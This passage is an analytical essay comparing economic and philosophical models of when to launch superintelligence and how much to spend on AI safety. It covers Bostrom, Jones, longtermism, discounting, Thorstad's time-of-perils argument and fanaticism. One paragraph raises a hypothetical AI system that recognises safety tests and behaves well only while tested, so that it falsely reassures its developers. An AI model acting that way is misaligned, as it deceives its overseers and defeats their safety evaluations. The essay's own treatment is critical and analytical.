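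His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never. If nobody ever launches it, people have 40 years left on average. If someone launches it and it goes well, medicine keeps everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07 per cent of healthy young adults in rich countries die each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a chance *x* of disaster, launching raises life expectancy if

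(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so that

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

People who wanted only to live as long as possible would accept any risk below about 97 per cent if success meant living another 1,400 years rather than 40. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

The arithmetic is right, but the 97 per cent threshold depends on several generous assumptions. One is that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Economists often apply a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later benefits and harms count for less. At 3 per cent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today and one of 40 years is worth about 18, which lowers the threshold to about 44 per cent. Two other assumptions are that other medical progress will never extend lives much and that humanity can never revisit the decision.

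### How long to wait

A patient may postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it, and Bostrom's next model allows the same for AI. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5 per cent of the people still alive die in each year of waiting, which gives an average of 40 years left. Waiting makes sense for as long as it removes more risk than it costs in lives. More precisely, it pays to wait while

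yearly fall in risk > yearly deaths among people whom a launch now would save

apart from a small correction for the deaths that would still occur after a successful launch. The table uses Bostrom's formula for an initial risk of 50 per cent, with no discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
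| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

If research reduces the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the first year of waiting lowers it from 50 to 49.5 per cent. That gain of half a percentage point is smaller than the loss, since 2.5 per cent of people die during the year and half of them would have survived a launch. Very fast progress also keeps the delay short, because the work is soon done. The delay is longest when progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

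Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. For an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, their effects are as follows:

- A 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the centuries that people might gain now count for less.
- If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the delay shrinks to 6.7 years.
- If extra years have diminishing value as well, it rises to a little over 8 years.

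Diminishing value means that ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, even though the average number of years is the same as if they didn't toss it. On the curve that Bostrom takes from health economics, a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as good.

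The size of the benefit matters much more in this case than any of these changes. If successful AI gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the best delay without discounting would be almost 20 years rather than 9.4. The case for haste therefore depends on AI greatly extending human life, not just being very useful.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, but the actual rate is 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.78 per cent of the population. Most people with 40 years left will not die in the next few years. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the actual death rate makes it worth waiting at first when the risk is above about 6 per cent, rather than the 19 per cent given by the model's rate. The death rate will rise as today's population ages,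 so the correction matters most for short delays.

Other medical advances would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without advanced AI, the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching advanced AI, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it. Somebody who wants both long lives and a low risk of extinction therefore has a good reason to fund research on ageing.

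### A short pause just before deployment

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Until a fully capable system exists, researchers must study weaker ones and guess which lessons will carry over. Afterwards, they can test the real system under tight restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then perhaps a year of slower gains, and eventually very little further progress.

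Suppose the risk is 20 per cent when such a system first exists, and that research at that point reduces it at a rate of 70 per cent a year. One month's work lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points, while about 0.2 per cent of the population dies in Bostrom's model, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Once progress has slowed to 2 per cent a year, another month removes only about 0.03 points and does more harm than good. Bostrom sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts a few months or a few years, and in some it is also best to develop the system faster so that the period of rapid safety progress starts sooner.

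A fixed pause is still a crude rule, because tests may show that a system is safer or more dangerous than expected. In another version of the model, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Passing a test at the outset would lower the estimated risk to about 20 per cent, and failing it would raise the estimate to about 80. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures.

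Bostrom admits that such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, and that they are useless if the people in charge ignore the results. The model also assumes that systems never try to pass the tests. A real system that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them would pass repeatedly while remaining dangerous, and each pass would make the developers more confident without good reason.

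The advice to move fast first and pause later also depends on somebody being able to pause. Bostrom distinguishes three ways this might happen. A leading developer could use its lead over competitors to pause, a government could impose a moratorium, or several governments could agree on a ban. He finds the first relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement powers and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months at most. Jones describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because slowing down alone would not stop the others. If they reach the dangerous stage early and then can't stop, moving fast will only have left less time for safety research.

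Government pauses could last longer but may go wrong in other ways. Bostrom's list of possible failures includes:

- work that moves to secret projects or less cautious countries;
- an exemption for the military, which would make AI research more secretive and more destructive;
- faster chips and better algorithms that accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ends;
- a temporary measure that becomes permanent.

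These are all plausible, but he gives no probabilities for them. They are good reasons to design a pause carefully, with inspections and a set review date, but weaker reasons to reject one.

### More money or more life

In an earlier study, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers an AI that could make the economy grow much faster but might also cause human extinction. How much risk is worth taking for greater wealth depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

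Jones's 2023 draft of *The A.I. Dilemma* considers an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption, because a 10 per cent gain in consumption then outweighs a 1 per cent chance of losing that year of life. Americans currently value a year of life at about 6 times their yearly consumption, and the figure rises as they get richer.

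With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and the value of life rises slowly. It reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich, after 40 years. The chance of extinction by then is

1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 0.33

or one in three. With stronger risk aversion, extra consumption soon adds very little. In the next case that Jones considers, it is best to stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. With still stronger aversion, the limit is 2 per cent. In a related version, in which the danger comes only once, Jones gives a tolerable risk of 33 per cent for logarithmic utility and 2 per cent or less for stronger aversion. The intuition is that a family with three televisions gains little from a fourth, but would very much like more years in which to enjoy the first three.

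Even with logarithmic utility, the 33 per cent figure is sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 per cent rather than 1, it is best not to run the AI at all.

If AI also halves death rates, the tolerable risk rises again, to about 25 per cent even for the more risk-averse people in Jones's model. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra possessions do, and dying of cancer is as bad for a person as being killed by AI. This brings Jones close to Bostrom. People might consistently refuse a 3 per cent risk of extinction to become richer but accept a far higher one to live longer.

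People would also disagree about that choice because they have different amounts to lose. In Bostrom's modest case, AI adds 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with 9 years left then gains life expectancy at any risk below 1 − 9/29, or 69 per cent. For a 20-year-old with 60 years left, the limit is 1 − 60/80, or 25 per cent. Poor people also have more to gain from growth than rich people, so Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner.

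Bostrom rejects the argument that a person of 80 has already had a full life and so has a weaker claim than the young, partly because old people themselves don't seem to agree. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This shows that they value their remaining time, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more of it.

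### What people actually want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out most of what people care about. He expects that if ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, few would answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent, and many would find the question absurd. This is a plausible guess rather than a survey result, and Bostrom doesn't test it in his model. He takes his curve for diminishing value from studies of ordinary health decisions, which are a poor guide to how people feel about the end of the world.

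People alive today also care about others. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. Häggström replies that this covers only people who already exist, whereas he also cares about later generations. His reply matters even on a person-affecting view, because extinction would frustrate the wishes of any existing person who wants humanity to continue, whether or not future people have claims of their own.

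A small change to the go/no-go model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as another 40 years of their own life, and that humanity will survive if nobody launches superintelligence. In the modest case, launching is better only if

(1 − *x*) × (60 + 40) > 40 + 40

which lowers the tolerable risk from 33 to 20 per cent. With a possible lifespan of 1,400 years, the same concern for humanity lowers it only from 97 to 94 per cent. To bring it down to about 57 per cent, people would have to value humanity's survival as much as 1,000 years of their own lives. Some might, but the models contain no evidence about how many.

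Häggström also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and he criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. This objection is about how the decision is made, so it would hold even if the calculation were correct.

Bostrom responds that he never offered the calculation as a complete guide to policy. He treats the choice between now and never as only a first step, and writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He explicitly leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He has also told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a better moral theory and is worth examining separately.

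Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this part first. Philosophers routinely examine one moral view at a time, and this is reasonable, but the surgery comparison and the nautical motto are easier to remember than the restrictions. A company that quotes the 97 per cent threshold to justify its speed would be misusing the paper, because even on Bostrom's assumptions, waiting for a while is often better than launching at once.

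### What money costs and what delay costs

Jones's case for spending on safety and Bostrom's case against long delays can both be right, because spending reduces consumption, while delay leads to more deaths if AI would otherwise have saved lives.

The running example makes the difference clear. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay has to lower the chance of extinction by at least

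62,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0078

or 0.78 percentage points, to save as many lives as it costs. That is about 6,200 times the reduction that measure B needs in order to match measure A. In Jones's terms, a 0.78 per cent chance of death is worth $78,000 per person, so a year's delay would cost nearly as much as spending a whole year's GDP on safety. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the required reduction is 0.078 points.

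People who doubt that AI will extend lives much should therefore be far more willing to wait. Delay would then mainly mean slower growth, and most people would presumably resemble the risk-averse people in Jones's model, who accept a risk of 2 per cent or less in exchange for growth. But anyone who expects cures for ageing soon after the launch has to take the downside of delay seriously, even if the risk of extinction is high.

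Both have reason to pay for safety research first. In Bostrom's formula, with an initial risk of 50 per cent, raising the rate of progress from 10 to 50 per cent a year shortens the best delay from 9.4 to 3.9 years and cuts the risk at launch from 19 to 3 per cent. No one knows whether any amount of money could speed up the research that much, but if it could, existing people would get a safer launch and fewer of them would die waiting for it.

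## How much should people not yet born count?

Human extinction would kill 8 billion people and also prevent the births of everyone who would have come after them. Suppose those later births would have numbered 100 billion, or 100 million a year for a thousand years, which is slightly fewer a year than now. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, measure B matches measure A when it cuts the chance of catastrophe by

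10,000 / (8,000,000,000 + 100,000,000,000) ≈ 0.00000009

or about 1 in 11 million. Counting only people alive today, the break-even reduction was 1.25 in a million, more than 13 times as high. And a thousand years is a short future compared with the ones that longtermists have in mind.

### The case for longtermism

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many people the universe could support. The supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way has about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling them sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a minute part of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. Since 1 per cent of a billion years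 is 10 million years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Bostrom's later case for launching superintelligence fairly soon counts only people alive today. For them, a year's delay might have to cut the chance of extinction by as much as 0.78 percentage points to be worthwhile. If people not yet born also count, and humanity could have a billion good years ahead, a cut of one in a billion is enough to justify the same delay.

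*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the most careful version of the argument. It defines strong longtermism as the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are close to the best for the far future, and most of their benefits come then. The far future begins about a century from now.

Greaves and MacAskill start with the number of future lives. If humanity stays on Earth, lasts a million years like a typical mammal species, and has 10 billion lives a century, then 10^14 people are still to come. They treat this as a very cautious figure and prefer at least 10^24, because even a small chance that people settle other star systems, or that conscious digital minds exist, raises the expected number enormously.

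A large future matters to a decision only if somebody can affect it, and the effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some conditions last for a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. A dictatorship that used superintelligent AI to prevent every rebellion might be another. Anyone who can change the chance of entering such a condition can affect the far future without predicting it in detail.

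The last step is a comparison of costs. Nets that protect people from malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would remove a hundredth of it. That lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, so $100 lowers it by 1 in a trillion. With 10^14 lives to come, the $100 saves

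10^14 / 10^12 = 100 lives

in expectation, 4,000 times as many as the nets.

Greaves and MacAskill regard these figures for AI as conservative, but admit that no hard evidence supports them. With 10^14 future lives, spending on the better-understood dangers saves fewer lives than spending the same amount on the nets. Spending $100 on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003 lives, and spending it on preventing pandemics saves 0.02. Someone who doubts that people will ever settle space is therefore left with a case that depends mainly on a guess about AI.

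By the same guess, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 lives if only the 8 billion people alive today count, about a third as many as the nets. If 100 billion future people count too, it saves 0.11, about four times as many as the nets. Greaves and MacAskill list their cost estimates among the weakest points of their case, along with their use of tiny probabilities and our ignorance of the far future.

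### Does extinction wrong people who never exist?

The longtermist calculation treats preventing a happy life as a loss comparable to a death. Many people reject this. A couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong that child, because the child never exists. Thorstad cites the philosophers Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the view that a future without humanity need not be a catastrophe. In Narveson's view, morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. Extinction would then be terrible for the people it killed, but the 100 billion lives that never began would not add to the loss.

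The view that only people who already exist count has trouble with future people who will in fact exist. Suppose a government buries radioactive waste cheaply, knowing that it will leak in 300 years and kill thousands. On this view, the leak doesn't matter at all, which is hard to accept. A less strict version counts anyone whom an act makes worse off, whenever they live. But the cheap plan also changes taxes, jobs and where people settle, so couples meet and conceive at different times. After 300 years, none of the people alive would have been born under the safer plan. The victims' lives, though cut short, are worth living, so the cheap plan has not made them worse off. Yet choosing it still seems wrong, a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit named the non-identity problem.

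Greaves and MacAskill use climate change to argue against dismissing effects on people whose existence depends on our choices. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change which people are born. Someone who dismisses these effects would have to say that the welfare of those people gives governments no duty to limit warming.

A further difficulty is what philosophers call the asymmetry. Most people think nobody has a duty to have a child just because the child would be happy, but that it would be wrong to knowingly have a child whose short life would contain only pain. A person-affecting view easily explains the first judgement. The second is harder to explain, because if existence can be bad for the suffering child, it is unclear why it can't be good for the happy one. Simply accepting both judgements leads to an awkward conclusion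 about extinction. Any long future will contain some miserable lives. If preventing them is a benefit and preventing happy lives is no loss, extinction looks desirable apart from the harm it does to people already alive.

The view that every additional happy life makes the world better implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than 10 billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this conclusion repugnant, and philosophers have found no theory that avoids all such results without giving up something else that seems obvious.

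Someone undecided between these views might give each possible future life a hundredth of the weight of a present one. With 100 billion future lives, the break-even reduction is then about 1.1 in a million, only slightly lower than if future lives counted for nothing. With 10^14 future lives, it is about 1 in 100 million. People who agree on this weight can therefore still reach very different break-even figures if they disagree about how many people are likely to live in the future.

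Part of the longtermist case would still hold even if we had no duty to create people. Billions of people might live with or without a permanent AI dictatorship, but it would affect how well they lived. Greaves and MacAskill note that many person-affecting views can take that difference into account, although on the strictest ones, two futures with different inhabitants can't be compared.

### Three reasons for discounting

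People who count future lives may still give them less weight because they are further in the future. Governments routinely discount future costs and benefits in this way. The UK lowered its headline discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent in 2026 (University of York, 2026). At 3 per cent, a harm *t* years away keeps 1/1.03^*t* of its weight. A harm 5 years away keeps about 86 per cent, one 100 years away about 5 per cent, and one 500 years away less than a millionth.

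Whether this is reasonable depends on why the later harm counts for less. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) lists three parts of the old British rate: 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 2 per cent for economic growth and 1 per cent for the risk of catastrophe.

Pure time preference gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later. If the whole 3 per cent rate were pure time preference, someone deciding in 1526 should have thought one death that year worse than 2.6 million deaths in 2026. Even at 0.5 per cent, one death then would have outweighed twelve now. Greaves and MacAskill say that almost all moral philosophers reject pure time preference, and they admit that their argument fails if even a modest rate is right. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38 per cent supported a rate of zero. A defender can say that voters care more about the present and that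 a government should respect this, though the people who will be alive in 2526 cannot vote today.

Growth is a better reason to discount future benefits, because if our descendants are richer than us, an extra £100 will do them less good. As this doesn't apply to extra years of life, the Treasury's February guidance discounted effects on health and life at only 1.5 per cent. Growth is also a poor reason to discount protection against disaster, which helps when people have become poorer. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the independent review behind the change, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 1.5 per cent for projects such as preparing for pandemics. They recommend having no standard rate for effects more than 125 years away, because a small error in the rate compounds into a huge one. They want a direct analysis of people's welfare instead, and they think other methods suit irreversible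 losses such as extinction better than ordinary discounting.

The remaining reason to discount future benefits is uncertainty. A benefit planned for the year 2526 is worth less if there may be nobody left to enjoy it. This discount involves no bias against later people, and anyone who calculates expected values should apply it. Of the reasons for discounting, uncertainty also creates the most serious difficulty for longtermism.

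None of these discounts makes much difference to a catastrophe that is close. Suppose AI would kill everyone in 5 years' time. At 3 per cent, the 8 billion deaths count as 6.9 billion. But A's benefits also lie in the future, and 1,000 lives a year for ten years count as about 8,530. Counting only people alive today, the break-even reduction is

8,530 / 6,900,000,000 ≈ 0.00000124

or 1.24 in a million, almost exactly what it was without discounting. The unborn are another matter. Spread over a thousand years, the 100 billion later lives shrink to the equivalent of 3.3 billion at the time of the catastrophe. Including them brings the break-even reduction down to only 0.87 in a million, compared with 0.09 in a million if every life counts equally.

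### If every century is equally dangerous

Longtermists often say both that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that the first claim undermines the second. He grants that future people count fully, so his argument needs neither pure time preference nor a person-affecting view. He assumes that each century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction.

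Let *V* be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − *r*. If it does, it gains *v* and is then back where it started, with a future worth *V*. So

*V* = (1 − *r*) × (*v* + *V*)

Now suppose that somebody removes all of this century's risk and leaves the later risk as it was. Survival is certain, so the future is worth *v* + *V*, and the gain is

(*v* + *V*) − *V* = *v*

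The gain from removing this century's risk does not depend on *r*, the risk per century. If *r* is 20 per cent, the future is worth 4*v*, and removing this century's risk raises that to 5*v*. If *r* is 0.1 per cent, the value rises from 999*v* to 1,000*v*. The gain is *v* in both cases because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove now but also that humanity will probably die out sooner afterwards, and these two effects cancel exactly.

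Thorstad tries several changes that might make reducing risk astronomically valuable again. If each century is worth more than the last, reducing risk becomes more valuable, but high risk then lowers that value even more sharply. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, not just this one, is worth only 5/9 of *v* when the risk is 20 per cent per century.

This is a serious problem for Greaves and MacAskill's numbers. If the risk of extinction were constant, it would have to be 0.01 per cent a century for humanity to last a million years on average. Their cautious figure for AI alone is ten times that. The two figures are consistent only if the risk falls over time.

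The result helps measure A less than it may seem, because *v* is enormous. If a century contains 10 billion lives, B matches A's 10,000 by removing a millionth of this century's risk, whether that risk is high or low. When only living people counted and the risk was 1 per cent, B had to remove one 8,000th of it. Thorstad's argument rules out the claim that B must be trillions of times better than A, but a regulator who accepts the argument could still easily prefer B.

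### A time of perils

The usual reply is that the present is especially dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" when they first gain the power to destroy themselves, and that those that learn to control that power become fairly safe. If so, surviving this century would gain humanity far more than one extra century.

*High risk, low reward* calculates how much more a cut in risk is worth if the risk later falls. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20 per cent a century during the perils and lower afterwards. If the risk stayed constant, the same cut would be worth 0.1*v*.

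| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 27*v* | 0.1*v* |

The reply therefore works only if the danger ends within a few centuries, is then hundreds of times lower, and stays low for a very long time. In Thorstad's analogy, a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend should do almost anything to get through it, but a person who faces that chance every day for a year will almost certainly die, and may do better to enjoy the time left.

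Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk of extinction to fall. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how this would make extinction hundreds of times less likely. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but they will also develop more new technology, the source of many of the gravest dangers. Colonies on other planets would help against asteroids, but a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth would probably take them over too.

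However, Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* sets aside the reason that matters most here, which is that AI itself might end the perils. The paper mentions this only in a note, as a question too large for it to address. A reply on an online forum, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, takes it up. People face the danger of nuclear war every year, but they may face the danger of superintelligence arriving only once. If they survive it, or if superintelligence proves impossible to build, that risk doesn't return each century. A well-behaved superintelligence might then suppress the other risks as well.

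For this to work, the system would have to be powerful enough to stop every other threat, including hostile AI and weapons that nobody has yet invented. It would also have to remain both well-behaved and in place for thousands of years, without falling into the wrong hands. That is a lot to assume. But the longtermist doesn't need it to be likely. The forum reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of the best case in the table, with a constant risk otherwise, makes the cut worth about

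0.05 × 160*v* + 0.95 × 0.1*v* ≈ 8*v*

which is 80 times its value under a constant risk alone. When a reader asked why the chance should not be 0.5 per cent, the reply's author called the figure a subjective judgement. At 0.5 per cent the cut is worth only about 0.9*v*.

Uncertainty about the later level of risk also strengthens the longtermist's case. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the figure in the British government's 2006 Stern Review of climate change, gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. At a tenth of that risk, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks more realistic, the chance is 37 per cent. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should put the chance of survival at about 18 per cent, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the lower figure is right. Thorstad's argument, though very effective against anyone who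 is sure that the risk will stay high, is therefore much weaker against someone who is unsure.

### How soon, and how much is lost

People arguing about AI often confuse how soon a catastrophe may come with how far into the future its losses extend. To keep the two separate, the table shows B's break-even reduction in the running example for a catastrophe in 5 years and for one in 100 years, assuming that each kills 8 billion people and prevents 100 billion later lives.

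| Whose lives count | Catastrophe in 5 years | Catastrophe in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today, no discount | 1.25 in a million | None is enough, as almost all of them will have died |
| Everyone equally, no discount | 0.09 in a million | 0.09 in a million |
| Everyone, with a 3% discount | 0.87 in a million | 14 in a million |

The date of the danger does not change how much the longtermist in the second row values a given cut in risk, but it matters greatly to the people in the other two rows. Someone who cares only about the living has a strong reason to fund B if the danger is 5 years away and almost none if it is a century away. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive should therefore matter most to people who reject longtermism. If the danger is a century away, though, a longtermist might do better to invest the money and let later researchers, who will know more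 about the systems in question, decide how to spend it.

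## How should one decide when probabilities are tiny or unknown?

All the break-even figures so far are based on expected value. At the original figure of 1.25 in a million, saving 10,000 lives for certain is as good under that rule as a gamble that almost always achieves nothing. A regulator could accept every probability, count every life equally and still think expected value is the wrong way to combine them. Decision theorists have proposed several other rules, and the choice of rule can change the break-even figure by a factor of more than a thousand.

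### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Expected value calculations count every probability, however small. Suppose that 10^24 people may live in the future, the number Greaves and MacAskill prefer. A scheme with a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving them all would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, as many as measure A. Anyone with an implausible scheme could ask for the inspectors' budget, because nobody can show that its chance of success is below 1 in 10^20.

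*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor who has $2,000. The donor could spend it on bednets, which would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The research will almost certainly fail, but there is a tiny chance that the donation will bring infinitely many happy lives into existence. The research has the higher expected value however small that chance is.

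Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* so large that having that probability of getting *V* is better than getting *v* for certain.

Most people find fanaticism absurd, but rejecting it is also costly, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show with a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999^2, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like a bargain. After 50,000 exchanges, the chance that the ticket works is

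0.999^50,000 < 1/10^21

and the person dies that night.

There are only three possible responses. One is to accept the final ticket, which is fanatical. Another is to deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each is better than the one before. The third is to refuse one of the exchanges, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. A timid person thinks that, at some point, no increase in the reward could make up for a tiny fall in its probability.

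Timidity looks less sensible in particular cases. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of triggering a rescue that saves 1,000 people. An engineer redesigns the rescue to save 10,000, but 1 per cent of the time it partly fails and saves only 999. Each later redesign saves ten times as many people when it works and one fewer when it fails. Each redesign seems a clear improvement. After 1,000 of them, a failure saves nobody, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 to 9.9 per cent, but a success saves vastly more people. Somebody who rejects that trade must reject at least one redesign, and so give up a tenfold gain to protect one life in an unlikely case.

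The most natural defence of timidity is that value has a ceiling, so beyond some point extra happy lives add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas object that the importance of helping people on Earth would then depend on what happens in remote galaxies. If happy civilisations there had already brought total value close to the ceiling, ending extreme poverty here would hardly matter.

Wilkinson adds that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings are a good reason to distrust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, but they are not evidence that fanaticism is true.

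Fanaticism also leads to paradoxes. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 happy lives after one flip, 4 after two, 8 after three and so on. The expected prize is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite, though every actual prize is finite. In an example adapted from Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a fanatic who has won any prize would pay $100 to exchange it for a new game. Foreseeing this, the fanatic would pay $50 in advance to rule out the exchange, and so would pay to keep a prize they could have kept for free. It is unclear how much such infinite cases should affect ordinary decisions, and Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive. According to a *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he defends a middle position on which a reasonable person's preferences can be incomplete, and so neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

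The case for measure B relies on less extreme probabilities than the case for the positronium research. Greaves and MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries a risk of about one in a million, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. This comparison slightly overstates the case for B. A cyclist wears a helmet on thousands of rides, which guards against a sizeable risk over a lifetime, whereas the regulator may fund B only once. Greaves and MacAskill also concede that the case is less clear for an individual, whose $10,000 might lower the chance of extinction by only one in ten billion.

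Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence about the future's value supports a probability distribution that ordinary expected value theory cannot evaluate, although a strong enough extension of the theory can. A regulator who counts only the 8 billion people alive today avoids this problem, because the expected value is then always finite.

### Ignoring small probabilities

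A simple way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. It is difficult to decide what counts as very small, and *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists several suggested thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion but allows the threshold to vary between people. At break-even, B has a 1 in 800,000 chance of making the difference, which is small enough to ignore under Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but not under Monton's.

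Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how people group the possibilities. A 1 per cent chance of extinction over ten years is far above all three thresholds, but if the danger is spread evenly, the chance in any particular hour is only about 1 in 9 million. A regulator who assessed each hour separately could use Buffon's threshold to ignore them all, and so ignore the whole 1 per cent. The rule needs a principled way of grouping outcomes to prevent this absurd result.

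Grouping also matters for the safety measures. If their effects add up, 1,000 programmes like B would together lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 800, which is above Buffon's threshold. A regulator who applied that threshold to each programme separately would fund none of them. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* makes the same point with an asteroid and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores that chance, no system fires and the asteroid strikes, even though firing them all would probably have stopped it.

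A person who ignores small probabilities could avoid this result by considering what everyone does together. But then B counts as part of a worldwide effort whose chance of success is not negligible. This is a good argument for ordinary safety research, which many people fund. It also has the advantage of giving little support to an eccentric scheme that nobody else would support.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version called tail discounting. The decision maker ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a thin slice at each end, except to break ties. With slices of 1 in 10,000, a 1 per cent chance of extinction is far larger than the bottom slice, so B keeps almost its full value and the break-even reduction stays at about 1.25 in a million. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 20,000, however, B would count only as a tie-breaker.

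Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who ignore probabilities below a cut-off become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. If both risks fell below the cut-off, they would see no reason to reduce a 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction to 1 in 20 million. An estimate below the cut-off may also be wrong, as with Hansson's lifeboats. Ignoring tiny probabilities is a reasonable response to cranks' claims, whose probability nobody can estimate, but a poor response to a danger that experts put at 1 per cent.

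### Aversion to risk

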